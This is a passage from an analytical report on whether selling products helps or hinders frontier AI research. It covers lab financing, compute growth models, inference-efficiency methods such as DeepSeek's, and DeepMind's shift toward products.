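Products can also bring researchers in. A company can pay them partly in shares, which investors value largely by the sales they expect. Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of stock when the company went public, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. OpenAI reportedly dropped a rule that made new employees wait for their shares. The Decoder gave competition for talent as the likely reason, and suggested that people with less to lose might take more risks. That risk-taking would offset some of the caution that Tworek blames on high pay. A start-up with no product can also offer shares if investors believe it will earn money one day. A government lab can't offer shares, so it would have to attract researchers in other ways.

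Users also find things that a lab's own tests miss. Before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI had to pay its roughly 200 testers to use the system, and Brockman admits he didn't expect the public to love it. OpenAI had already trained the much better GPT-4, and its staff saw mainly the older model's flaws. A lab would also be less likely to discover the problem Vallone worked on, users becoming attached to a chatbot, among its own engineers. Chen argues that deployment improves research by speeding up this kind of feedback, even if the lab doesn't train on the data.

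Deadlines and rivals can force a lab to choose between projects. Brockman describes the end of Sora as a painful decision that let OpenAI concentrate on fewer things. The same pressure that made it hard for Tworek to get chips also led OpenAI to close Sora, an app that was using many of them. Whether such choices speed up research depends on which projects the lab drops, and commercial pressure is a better guide to what customers want now than to which idea will matter in five years.

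### What would settle it

If OpenAI published how many people worked on research, infrastructure, products and sales each year, outsiders could at least see whether research was shrinking as a share of its staff, but there seem to be no such figures. According to Anthropic's prospectus, revenue per employee was $6.6 million over twelve months, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure separates research from product work. Counts based on job titles would also mislead, since someone like Wang could count as a researcher while building a voice feature.

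OpenAI's records of computing credits would be more useful. They should show who asked for compute before and after the code red, what it was for, and how much they got. An auditor could compare requests of similar size and quality to see whether work not closely related to ChatGPT became less likely to be approved. The records would also show whether the compute denied to those projects went to products or to other research.

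To find out whether any of this slowed capability growth, researchers would have to compare research output before and after a change of focus, as Azoulay and colleagues did. Rival labs would be poor controls because they respond to the same competition, and often to OpenAI itself. Labs also keep many of their best results secret. And if unusual research takes as long to produce results in AI as it did in biology, any damage from decisions made in December 2025 might not be visible until about 2030.

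## Does revenue pay for larger training runs?

Revenue does pay for larger training runs, though until 2026 it did so mostly by attracting outside funding. Sales at OpenAI and Anthropic fell well short of costs, and investors covered the gap because they expected sales to grow. Labs can spend revenue directly on compute, and they can also use it to persuade investors and lenders to fund far more compute than current sales would buy. A lab that drops its products loses the revenue at once, but how much investment it loses depends on what investors believe about its future.

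### Why OpenAI took on investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. In March 2019 it set up a company, OpenAI LP, in which investors could buy a stake. OpenAI (2019) said it would need billions of dollars for cloud compute, staff and supercomputers, because it had decided to scale up much faster than its founders had planned. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Any returns beyond that would go to the nonprofit, which kept control of the company.

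*OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) described Microsoft's new $1 billion investment as petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need. In the STVP talk *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a speaker from OpenAI said that remaining a nonprofit would be preferable in some ways, but that data centres cost too much.

OpenAI's need for investors doesn't explain why it needed customers. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it would focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. Microsoft still invested a billion dollars, more than three years before ChatGPT, so investors will sometimes put that much into a research-first lab. By 2025, however, OpenAI was spending about $8 billion a year on research compute alone.

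### OpenAI's account of its growth

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gives the best-known statement of the financing argument in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). She describes a "flywheel" in which compute leads to better models, better models lead to better products, and revenue from those products pays for more compute. She gives three years of figures for compute, measured by the electrical power of OpenAI's data centres, and for annualised revenue, which is the latest pace of sales projected over a full year.

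| | Data-centre power | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

The match, though striking, is weak evidence that revenue paid for the compute. Friar mostly explains it as compute driving revenue. She writes that OpenAI's ability to serve customers tracks its available compute, and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. If a shortage of chips was limiting sales, the table would look the same even if investors had paid for every chip.

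Investors paid for much of OpenAI's spending in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's revenue that year at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on accounts that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. (The year's revenue is lower than Friar's figure because sales were growing.) Revenue covered 38% of costs and was less than the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute. Some of the costs may not have been cash, so investors probably paid somewhat less than the full difference.

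A lab growing this fast could hardly have paid for its data centres from its own revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a large project for Anthropic. The project involves about $35 billion of debt for a little over one gigawatt of chips, and $15.2 billion of loans for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. That comes to very roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, perhaps more if the loans do not cover the whole cost of the buildings. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of revenue to capacity, a gigawatt brings in about $10 billion a year. A lab that triples its capacity in a year has to add two gigawatts for each one it already has. Those two cost some $90 billion, nine times the annual revenue from the existing gigawatt.

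Labs get around this by renting the chips. A cloud company or a group of lenders pays for them, and the lab repays the money over several years. Sales then matter mostly as evidence of demand. Friar says OpenAI commits capital in stages "against real demand signals", so a rise in usage helps to justify the next stage.

### What Anthropic's sales pay for

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that after the costs of serving customers, marketing and paying partners, the company kept 2% of this revenue (about $20 million) in the earlier period and 66% (about $10.7 billion) in the later one. Anthropic's compute for its own work cost at least $1.2 billion in the earlier period and $5.9 billion in the later one, so the money left from sales went from covering about 2% of this compute to covering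 all of it. Salaries and other costs more than used up the remaining billions, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

Another way to see the change is to divide revenue by the whole compute bill, including research.

| | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.40 |
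| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $0.67 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $1.72 |

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the figure for late 2025, and Sacra gives the latest one. Anthropic links the jump to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Its compute bill was largely fixed when demand surged, so most of the extra revenue came without extra compute costs. But this also means that Anthropic ordered much of the compute behind its 2026 sales between late 2024 and mid-2025, when it was earning around 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, so investors had to fund it before the revenue came in.

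Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) raised the objection that the more customers a lab wins, the more it has to spend on serving them. This was a serious problem for Anthropic in early 2025, when serving took 88 cents of each dollar of revenue. By early 2026 it took 15 cents. Sales growth can therefore help research a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the margin. A lab with many free users may be closer to Anthropic's position in early 2025.

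The margin can also shrink again. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing by 144% the quarter before. Lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term compute. The loss also includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, and the quarter would have been profitable without that charge.

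### Investors and lenders

By mid-2026, Anthropic had used little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The $10 billion difference is only a rough estimate of what the company had used, because Sacra puts the total raised at about $125 billion. Most of the capital is recent, including $65 billion from May 2026. It mainly allows Anthropic to sign compute contracts that it could not otherwise promise to pay for.

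Anthropic put its contract commitments at $895.4 billion in an amended prospectus on 2 November. It expects another $150 billion to $175 billion of compute payments outside that total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Counts based on the original prospectus were lower. Tom's Hardware counted between $782 billion and $807 billion, and Mowshowitz about $800 billion. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of it.

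Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion by the end of September 2027. At its third-quarter pace, it would earn $68 billion in that time, so these payments would take all its revenue. It expects to pay about $447.5 billion of the total before 2031, an average of $105 billion a year. Anthropic has therefore bought compute for a much larger business than it has now. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2026 that a lab could go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold growth in a year and got fivefold growth, according to the Hindustan Times. Expected sales limit how much compute a lab can safely order, even when it has plenty of cash.

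Even at Anthropic, whose sales now cover its research compute, investors supply far more money than operations do. The company went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the proceeds. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that six technology companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The total of about $105 billion is 16 times the $6.6 billion in cash that Anthropic's operations produced in the first nine months of the year.

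An AI company can borrow more than it earns in a year. According to Epoch AI's case study, Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders agreed to provide nearly $50 billion, much of it before revenue surged in 2026. To finance the chips, they lend to a company set up to buy them and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If it stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the chips.

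The lenders relied on other companies as well as Anthropic. Broadcom, which benefits when these chips are installed, promised to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion chip loan. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise pays 8.5%. The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of the difference in rates. Google gave similar support for the data centres.

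The loans show that a lab can get a lot of compute without a large profit, or even much revenue. But lenders and suppliers need to believe that someone will make the lease payments for five years. Anthropic could point to revenue that had grown roughly tenfold in a year. A lab with no plans to sell anything would need a rich owner, a government or very patient shareholders to give them the same confidence. Broadcom and Google might back such a lab, but they would take on much more risk to sell the same chips.

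### Labs with other sources of money

Google and Meta pay for their labs largely from other businesses, such as advertising. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Meta about 2.3 million, while OpenAI rented about 1.7 million. Google's and Meta's labs had to share their companies' chips with other users, but a lab can still have as much compute as OpenAI without earning the money itself.

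A lab funded by a parent company still depends on revenue from the parent's customers, and the parent's profits limit how much it can spend. Epoch AI says that spending on AI chips and data centres already takes up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies leading the construction. That spending has been growing by about 70% a year, which buys two to three times as much computing capacity each year because chips also improve. With a fixed share of such a budget, a lab's compute would grow more slowly than OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, when it quadrupled each year. A parent can also raise the lab's share, as Meta probably did in late 2025, but only until the lab receives the whole budget.

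Meta's case also suggests that capability depends on more than compute. Meta had more chips than OpenAI but was still trying to catch up in the spring of 2026. It is unclear, however, how many of those chips its researchers could use.

SpaceXAI's deal with Anthropic is some direct evidence that chips move towards labs with strong sales. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, according to the prospectus of SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, quoted by Willison (2026). The deal included all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. SpaceXAI had used the equivalent of perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 in total at the end of 2025, so a lab with rich backers rented out nearly half of that to a competitor with more customers. SpaceXAI kept training its next model at Colossus 2, which it was expanding, so its own research compute may not have fallen.

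Investors have also funded labs with no sales in prospect, such as OpenAI in 2019 and Safe Superintelligence now. Anthropic was another when it raised $124 million in May 2021 to begin its research. Its round in May 2026, when annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, was more than 500 times as large. Revenue doesn't explain all of that increase, because Anthropic's models had also improved enormously and investors had become much keener on AI in general. Some investors might have funded Anthropic for its models' capability even if it had never sold access to them. But no private lab seems to have raised tens of billions of dollars a year on capability alone.

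### A model of two labs

A simple model shows how much compute growth a lab could give up by dropping its products without ending up with less compute for research. Suppose a product lab uses two thirds of its compute for research, about Anthropic's share in early 2026, and its total compute quadruples every year. A pure research lab starts with the same total and uses all of it for research, but its compute doubles every year. Doubling is at the low end of what a lab would get from a fixed share of a big technology company's AI budget.

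If each lab starts with one unit of compute, then after *t* years:

product lab's research compute = ⅔ × 4ᵗ

research lab's research compute = 2ᵗ

The research lab begins with 50% more research compute. The product lab catches up when 2ᵗ = 1.5, after 0.58 years, or seven months. After two years the product lab has 10.7 units of research compute, 2.7 times the research lab's 4. It could then do a much larger training run, though it might choose a smaller one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

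More generally, if the product lab's research share is *s*, the two labs' yearly growth factors are *p* and *r*, and the research lab starts with *k* times the product lab's total compute, the product lab catches up after

*t* = log(*k* / *s*) / log(*p* / *r*) years.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Product lab catches up after | Its research compute after two years, relative to the research lab's |
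|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 2.7 times |
| Research lab's compute triples each year | 17 months | 1.2 times |
| Research lab's compute quadruples each year | never | 0.67 times |
| Product lab's compute only triples each year | 12 months | 1.5 times |
| Product lab uses half its compute for research | 12 months | 2 times |
| Product lab uses a third of its compute for research | 19 months | 1.3 times |
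| Research lab starts with four times the compute | 31 months | 0.67 times |

The growth rates matter most. If the research lab grows even slightly more slowly than the product lab, it eventually loses its lead, but this takes three years if the research lab grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and the product lab by a factor of 4.

A larger starting budget can also keep the research lab ahead for several years, which matters for a public lab if a government is willing to outspend the companies from the start. Changing how the product lab divides its compute over time has less effect. After two years the product lab has four times as much total compute as the research lab, so it would have to devote less than a quarter of it to research before the research lab had more research compute.

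Capability probably depends on all the research a lab has done, as well as on how many chips it is using now. If capability is measured by total research compute used since the start, the product lab needs 12 months to catch up instead of seven, so the research lab's early advantage lasts longer than in the basic model. After two years, the product lab has used 1.7 times as much research compute as the research lab.

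The research lab might also use its chips better, because product launches don't distract its staff. To match the product lab after two years, it would have to make 2.7 times as much progress per unit of research compute. The testimony from OpenAI's staff doesn't come close to establishing an effect that large, although one successful new method could produce it.

### When the money runs out

The model also assumes that the product lab can keep quadrupling its compute. This is probably its weakest assumption, because the world's supply of chips is growing more slowly. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, so their share would reach about 80% within five years. A shortage would also hurt a research lab, and a product lab with strong sales could probably outbid it for chips.

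A fall in demand would be better for the research lab. If the product lab's compute quadruples in the first year and then stops growing because customers spend less than it expected, the research lab catches up again five months later. But its backers would have to keep doubling its compute while the rest of the industry is in trouble. Investors who had hoped to sell the finished technology might stop funding the lab at that point, though a government might continue.

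A lab could also raise money as a product company and then stop selling. If Anthropic had dropped its products right after its listing, it would have had about $237 billion, counting the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September and the $105 billion from selling shares, but not what it had earned and spent since September. That is more than three times the $69.8 billion in payments due by September 2027. Those payments are about three times what it spent on compute in the previous year, so its research could have grown very quickly for a while without any customers.

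The founders might be able to do this over other shareholders' objections, because they hold 50.1% of the votes. But $237 billion is only about half of what Anthropic has promised to pay before 2031, and the money would also have to cover salaries. Within a few years the company would need at least another $210 billion for the contracts, and it would have to ask investors for it after giving up its revenue.

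## Does serving customers make AI research more efficient?

Serving customers probably makes research somewhat more efficient, because much of modern training consists of running models, and a lab with many users has a strong reason to make its models cheap to run. But researchers would want cheap inference even without customers, and can copy methods other labs publish, so customers account for only part of the gain. Customers can also push a lab towards models that are cheap rather than as capable as possible. GPT-5 looks like an example of this, but OpenAI probably had other reasons for making it smaller.

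### When serving costs more than training

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about 2*N* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the model's number of parameters (another name for its weights), because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6*N* operations per token: 2*N* for the model's prediction and about 4*N* to work out how each parameter should change. If a lab trains a model on *D* tokens and then serves *T* tokens, it needs about

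6*ND* + 2*NT* operations.

The two terms are equal when *T* = 3*D*. For a model trained on one trillion tokens, serving has therefore used more computation than training once the model has served more than three trillion tokens, counting both user input and model output.

Serving overtakes training much sooner when measured in chip time. A model has to finish each token of its answer before it can start the next, so the chips spend most of their time fetching data from memory. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) assumes that chips run at 50% of their top speed in training but only 1% when writing answers. At those rates, an operation takes 50 times as much chip time in serving as in training, and serving overtakes training after 0.06*D* tokens of output. The 1% is pessimistic for a large lab, which can process many users' requests together.

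### Smaller models, trained for longer

A lab that expects many users can lower its total bill by training a smaller model on more data. Sardana and colleagues start from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It estimates a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*ᵅ + *B* ÷ *D*ᵝ

*E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other constants come from experiments. Since *N* and *D* appear in separate terms, a smaller model can often reach the same loss as a larger one by training on more data. The DeepMind researchers looked for the lowest loss they could get from a fixed training budget, and arrived at a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues instead fix the loss and look for the model that costs least to train and serve.

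In their main example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead reduces total computation by 17%. The figures below follow from that reduction and the formula for computation.

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.6 trillion tokens | 1.3 trillion tokens |
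| Operations for training | 4.8 × 10²² | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Operations for serving | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total | 10.0 × 10²² | 8.3 × 10²² |

The smaller model takes about 15% more computation to train and 46% less to serve. As the number of users grows, the best choice shifts further toward smaller models trained on more data. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model while serving 10 trillion tokens, Sardana and colleagues recommend training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data, which reduces total computation by 28%.

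Training that second model takes 29% more computation than a lab without customers would need to reach the same quality. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so the extra computation equals two months of growth. The effect on total research spending is smaller. Final training runs made up a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so making them 29% more expensive would have added 3% to the total.

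The savings may be slightly smaller than these examples suggest. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that small models kept improving with more data, but more slowly than a formula based on ordinary training runs predicts.

A lab without customers might prefer small models too. Researchers often let a model attempt a hard problem many times, and a model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same computation. Suppose a large model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and a model half its size solves it in 20%. If the large model makes four attempts and the small one makes eight, the large model has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once, and the small one has an 83% chance.

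*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off with 106 models. It found that when a model makes repeated attempts at each problem, it is more efficient to use a much smaller model, trained on far more data than the Chinchilla law recommends. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the result may not hold at the frontier. The study also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which is useful only when someone can check the answers. Still, a lab that uses its own models heavily seems to have much the same reason to train smaller ones as a lab that serves customers.

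### How DeepSeek made inference cheaper

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes its methods in detail, has cut the cost of inference in several ways. One is to build mixture-of-experts models, in which most of the parameters belong to many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one such model, which has 671 billion parameters. In most of its layers, each token goes to eight of 256 experts, plus one expert that handles every token, so only 37 billion parameters are active for each token. *N* in the cost formula is then 37 billion.

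The same design reduces the computation needed for training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the training computation for DeepSeek-V3 at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. The earlier DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters but needs only 155 billion operations per token, well under half as many as Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

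DeepSeek also reduced the memory a model needs while it generates text. For each new token, a mechanism called attention uses information from the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the model stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to take from it. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text, and the chip must reread it for every new token. DeepSeek-V2 compresses each token's key and value into one much shorter list and stores only that. According to the Huawei paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%.

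Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 327 for Qwen and 516 for Llama. A 100,000-token conversation therefore takes 7 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V3 and 52 in Llama. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and nothing else to store could hold 11 such conversations with DeepSeek-V3 but only one with Llama, so it could serve more people at once with DeepSeek-V3.

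When processing a million tokens of text, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) needs a tenth as much cache as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 27% as much computation for each new token. The main cache of the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 as much as in DeepSeek's first model.

Low-precision arithmetic stores each number with fewer digits. Using eight bits per number instead of 16 halves the memory needed and can speed up calculations, though it introduces rounding errors. Developers had mainly used low precision for inference, but DeepSeek adapted it to train DeepSeek-V3. In tests on two smaller models, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell by less than 0.25% relative to 16-bit training. This is a fairly clear case of a method for cheap inference also making research cheaper.

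In distillation, a model learns from the output of a more capable one. DeepSeek used it to transfer some of the ability of its reasoning model, R1, to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at such length. All of DeepSeek-V3's training after the initial text-prediction stage took only about 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run cost about $5.6 million. That well-known figure excludes the earlier research and experiments.

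### What cheaper inference does for research

In reinforcement learning, a model has to try its tasks again each time the training software adjusts its parameters, because the old attempts came from an earlier version. According to *Jet-RL* (2026), these attempts typically run on the same software that companies use to serve models.

Writing answers also takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements that put the share at about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. In its own tests, which had shorter answers, the share was 49% to 58%. In a typical 413-second step from one project, reported in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), the models spent about 300 seconds writing answers and 85 judging them, and updating the model took only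 about 10.

If writing attempts takes a fraction *r* of a step and becomes *k* times cheaper, the cost of the step falls to 1 − *r* + *r*/*k* of what it was. A lab could then afford this many more steps:

| Share of the step spent writing attempts | Steps per dollar if writing costs half as much | Steps per dollar if it costs a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 70% | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
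| 90% | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |

The cost of synthetic data would fall by nearly the full factor of two or four.

It's unclear how much of a frontier lab's research compute goes to these two uses. Suppose it is half. If inference then became twice as efficient, the lab could do a third more research for the same money. With compute growing fourfold a year, that equals two and a half months of growth. By the same measure, Anthropic could have gained at most about three and a half months in early 2026 by giving its serving chips to research. To make up for that, serving customers would have to make inference three times as efficient as researchers would have made it without them. OpenAI used half its compute for serving in 2025, so its inference would have had to use no compute at all to make up the difference.

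Some efficiency gains from serving also don't carry over to reinforcement learning. A training step often has to wait for its slowest attempt, so a few very long answers can leave many chips idle. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the training software must assign each token the same probability as the software that generated it. A small rounding error that no customer would notice can therefore distort the training. Jet-RL is meant to solve this by using the same 8-bit arithmetic for generation and training. Caching carries over more easily, because the model attempts the same task many times and only has to process the question once.

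### What users' data adds

Customers also give labs useful data. Their requests show what people want from a model, and a programmer who rejects a suggested change has pointed out a failure for free. User ratings can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which is most helpful for tasks that software can't check, such as giving good advice. For mathematics and coding, a lab needs problems with answers it can verify, which ordinary conversations don't usually provide.

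OpenAI had a huge number of ChatGPT users in 2025, yet Epoch AI suggests that it couldn't scale up reinforcement learning and similar training further for GPT-5 partly because it lacked high-quality data. DeepSeek produces much of this data automatically. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the company used standard methods after the text-prediction stage and that all the substantive changes were in the data, for which it built software to create tasks and practice environments on a large scale. DeepSeek has users too, and may have designed the tasks with their requests in mind. But a lab that can generate most of its training tasks loses less by having no customers.

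A public product also lets competitors collect data. Denain and Wu report that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. This can shorten Anthropic's lead, though it doesn't slow Anthropic's own research. A lab that kept its models private would be much harder to copy this way.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT model had used less than its predecessor. This might suggest that OpenAI chose a cheap model for its many users over a more capable one.

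Epoch AI gives a different main reason. Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and continues with post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Labs used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new post-training methods for reasoning models, and these models could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of post-training could make a model with $20 million of pre-training as good as one with $200 million of pre-training.

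OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but a large model takes more time and compute to run through its practice tasks, and OpenAI would have needed many experiments to get the methods working at that size. Inference costs therefore favoured a smaller model, but much of that inference was for research. Epoch AI mentions that a smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers as another possible reason, but doubts how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one for them.

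Commercial pressure probably had more effect on the timing of GPT-5's release. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A lab without customers might have waited for a larger model with the same post-training, which would probably have been more capable. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, so commercial pressure may have slowed capability growth only by delaying the training of the larger model.

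Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) discusses OpenAI's later measurements of how well its models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict unfamiliar code after pre-training alone. Raschka concludes that pre-training is still producing gains. These gains are consistent with Epoch AI's expectation but can't confirm it, because some could have come from better data or methods instead of more compute.

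OpenAI now sells cheap models alongside its most capable one. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that Sol and Luna each cost at most half as much as their predecessors, while the larger GPT-6 Astra remained available for harder work. But customers don't always want the lowest price. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.4 mini and nano*, OpenAI tripled the input price when it replaced GPT-5 mini with GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 54% on a difficult coding benchmark, up from 46% for the older model.

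DeepSeek's experience suggests that a focus on cheap models could do more harm to progress on expert-level science. The company claims that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, but acknowledges that much larger models are still better at scientific work that needs expert knowledge. Most customers may never notice that gap, so a lab that earned its money from the 95% would have less reason to close it, even though it would matter a great deal to someone trying to build superhuman AI.

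### Customers, price competition or scarce chips?

Crediting customers with these gains requires evidence that labs would not have made them otherwise. DeepSeek gives both commercial and research reasons for its work. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, it says that it compressed the cache to make long tasks cheaper for users. In *DeepSeek-V4*, published earlier in 2026, it says that handling long texts efficiently would let models reason for longer and help researchers study new ways of learning. Those research reasons would also apply to a lab with no users.

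A shortage of chips explains some of DeepSeek's methods better than the need to serve customers does. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Within a server, H800s exchange data at less than half the speed of H100s, and the links between servers are slower still. Zhao and colleagues report that, to reduce traffic over the slowest links, DeepSeek divided the model's 256 experts into eight groups, put each group on a separate server, and limited every token to four servers.

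Even a well-funded public lab that served no customers would face some of the same limits if it trained reasoning models. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the memory language models need grows more than tenfold a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%. They also call inference speed a "critical bottleneck" in reinforcement learning.

Price competition is probably where a public lab would differ most. *OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI compete for more cost-efficient AI models* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the three companies released models within about a week in July 2026 and promoted them largely on cost, after businesses had begun to question their AI bills. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 could do more work with far fewer tokens. Shorter answers would reduce the compute needed for each reinforcement learning attempt, so research could benefit from this competition. But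 a lower price can also come from a smaller profit margin. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that rivals' margins were very high and that Meta could charge much less, and Meta has advertising income to fall back on. OpenAI, by contrast, attributed its price cuts for Sol and Luna to better inference and caching, which its researchers can use too.

Scarcity may matter less than published research suggests, because DeepSeek explains its methods and OpenAI mostly doesn't. OpenAI's engineers may have found equally large savings while serving around a billion people. A public lab could copy DeepSeek's methods straight away, but to learn OpenAI's it would probably need to hire the engineers or merge with the company. How hard the lab then worked on new methods would depend partly on its budget. If a government met every shortage by buying more chips, the lab's researchers would have less reason to economise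 than those at a company that pays for each chip out of its own revenue.

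## What happened when Google turned DeepMind toward products?

Google was well behind OpenAI in language models when it turned DeepMind toward products in 2023, and less than three years later it had the best model. It fell behind again in 2026 and recovered that autumn. Fear of losing business probably helped Google catch up, mainly by making it concentrate its chips and researchers on one family of models, though a lab without customers could have made the same choice. The turn toward products also made DeepMind less attractive to scientists who wanted open-ended research. Some of its engineers blame the 2026 setback on a preoccupation with chat and search.

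### A lab without customers

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to work on general AI. Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, according to The Next Web. For the next nine years, Google ran it separately from Google Brain, its other main AI research team. DeepMind sold nothing to the public, and Google covered its losses.

| | DeepMind's revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
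| 2018 | £103 million | loss of £470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | loss of £477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | first profit |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | profit of £113 million |
| 2024 | £1,325 million | profit of £174 million |

In 2019 Google also waived a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind, an amount greater than two years of DeepMind's losses, according to Thomson's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020). Staff cost £473 million that year, roughly two thirds of DeepMind's spending, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. AIwire's *DeepMind, Google's AI Unit, Reports Big Loss* (2020) puts the 2019 loss at $649 million. OpenAI spent about eight times that amount on research compute alone in 2024, so a research-first lab was far cheaper to fund in the 2010s than it would be now.

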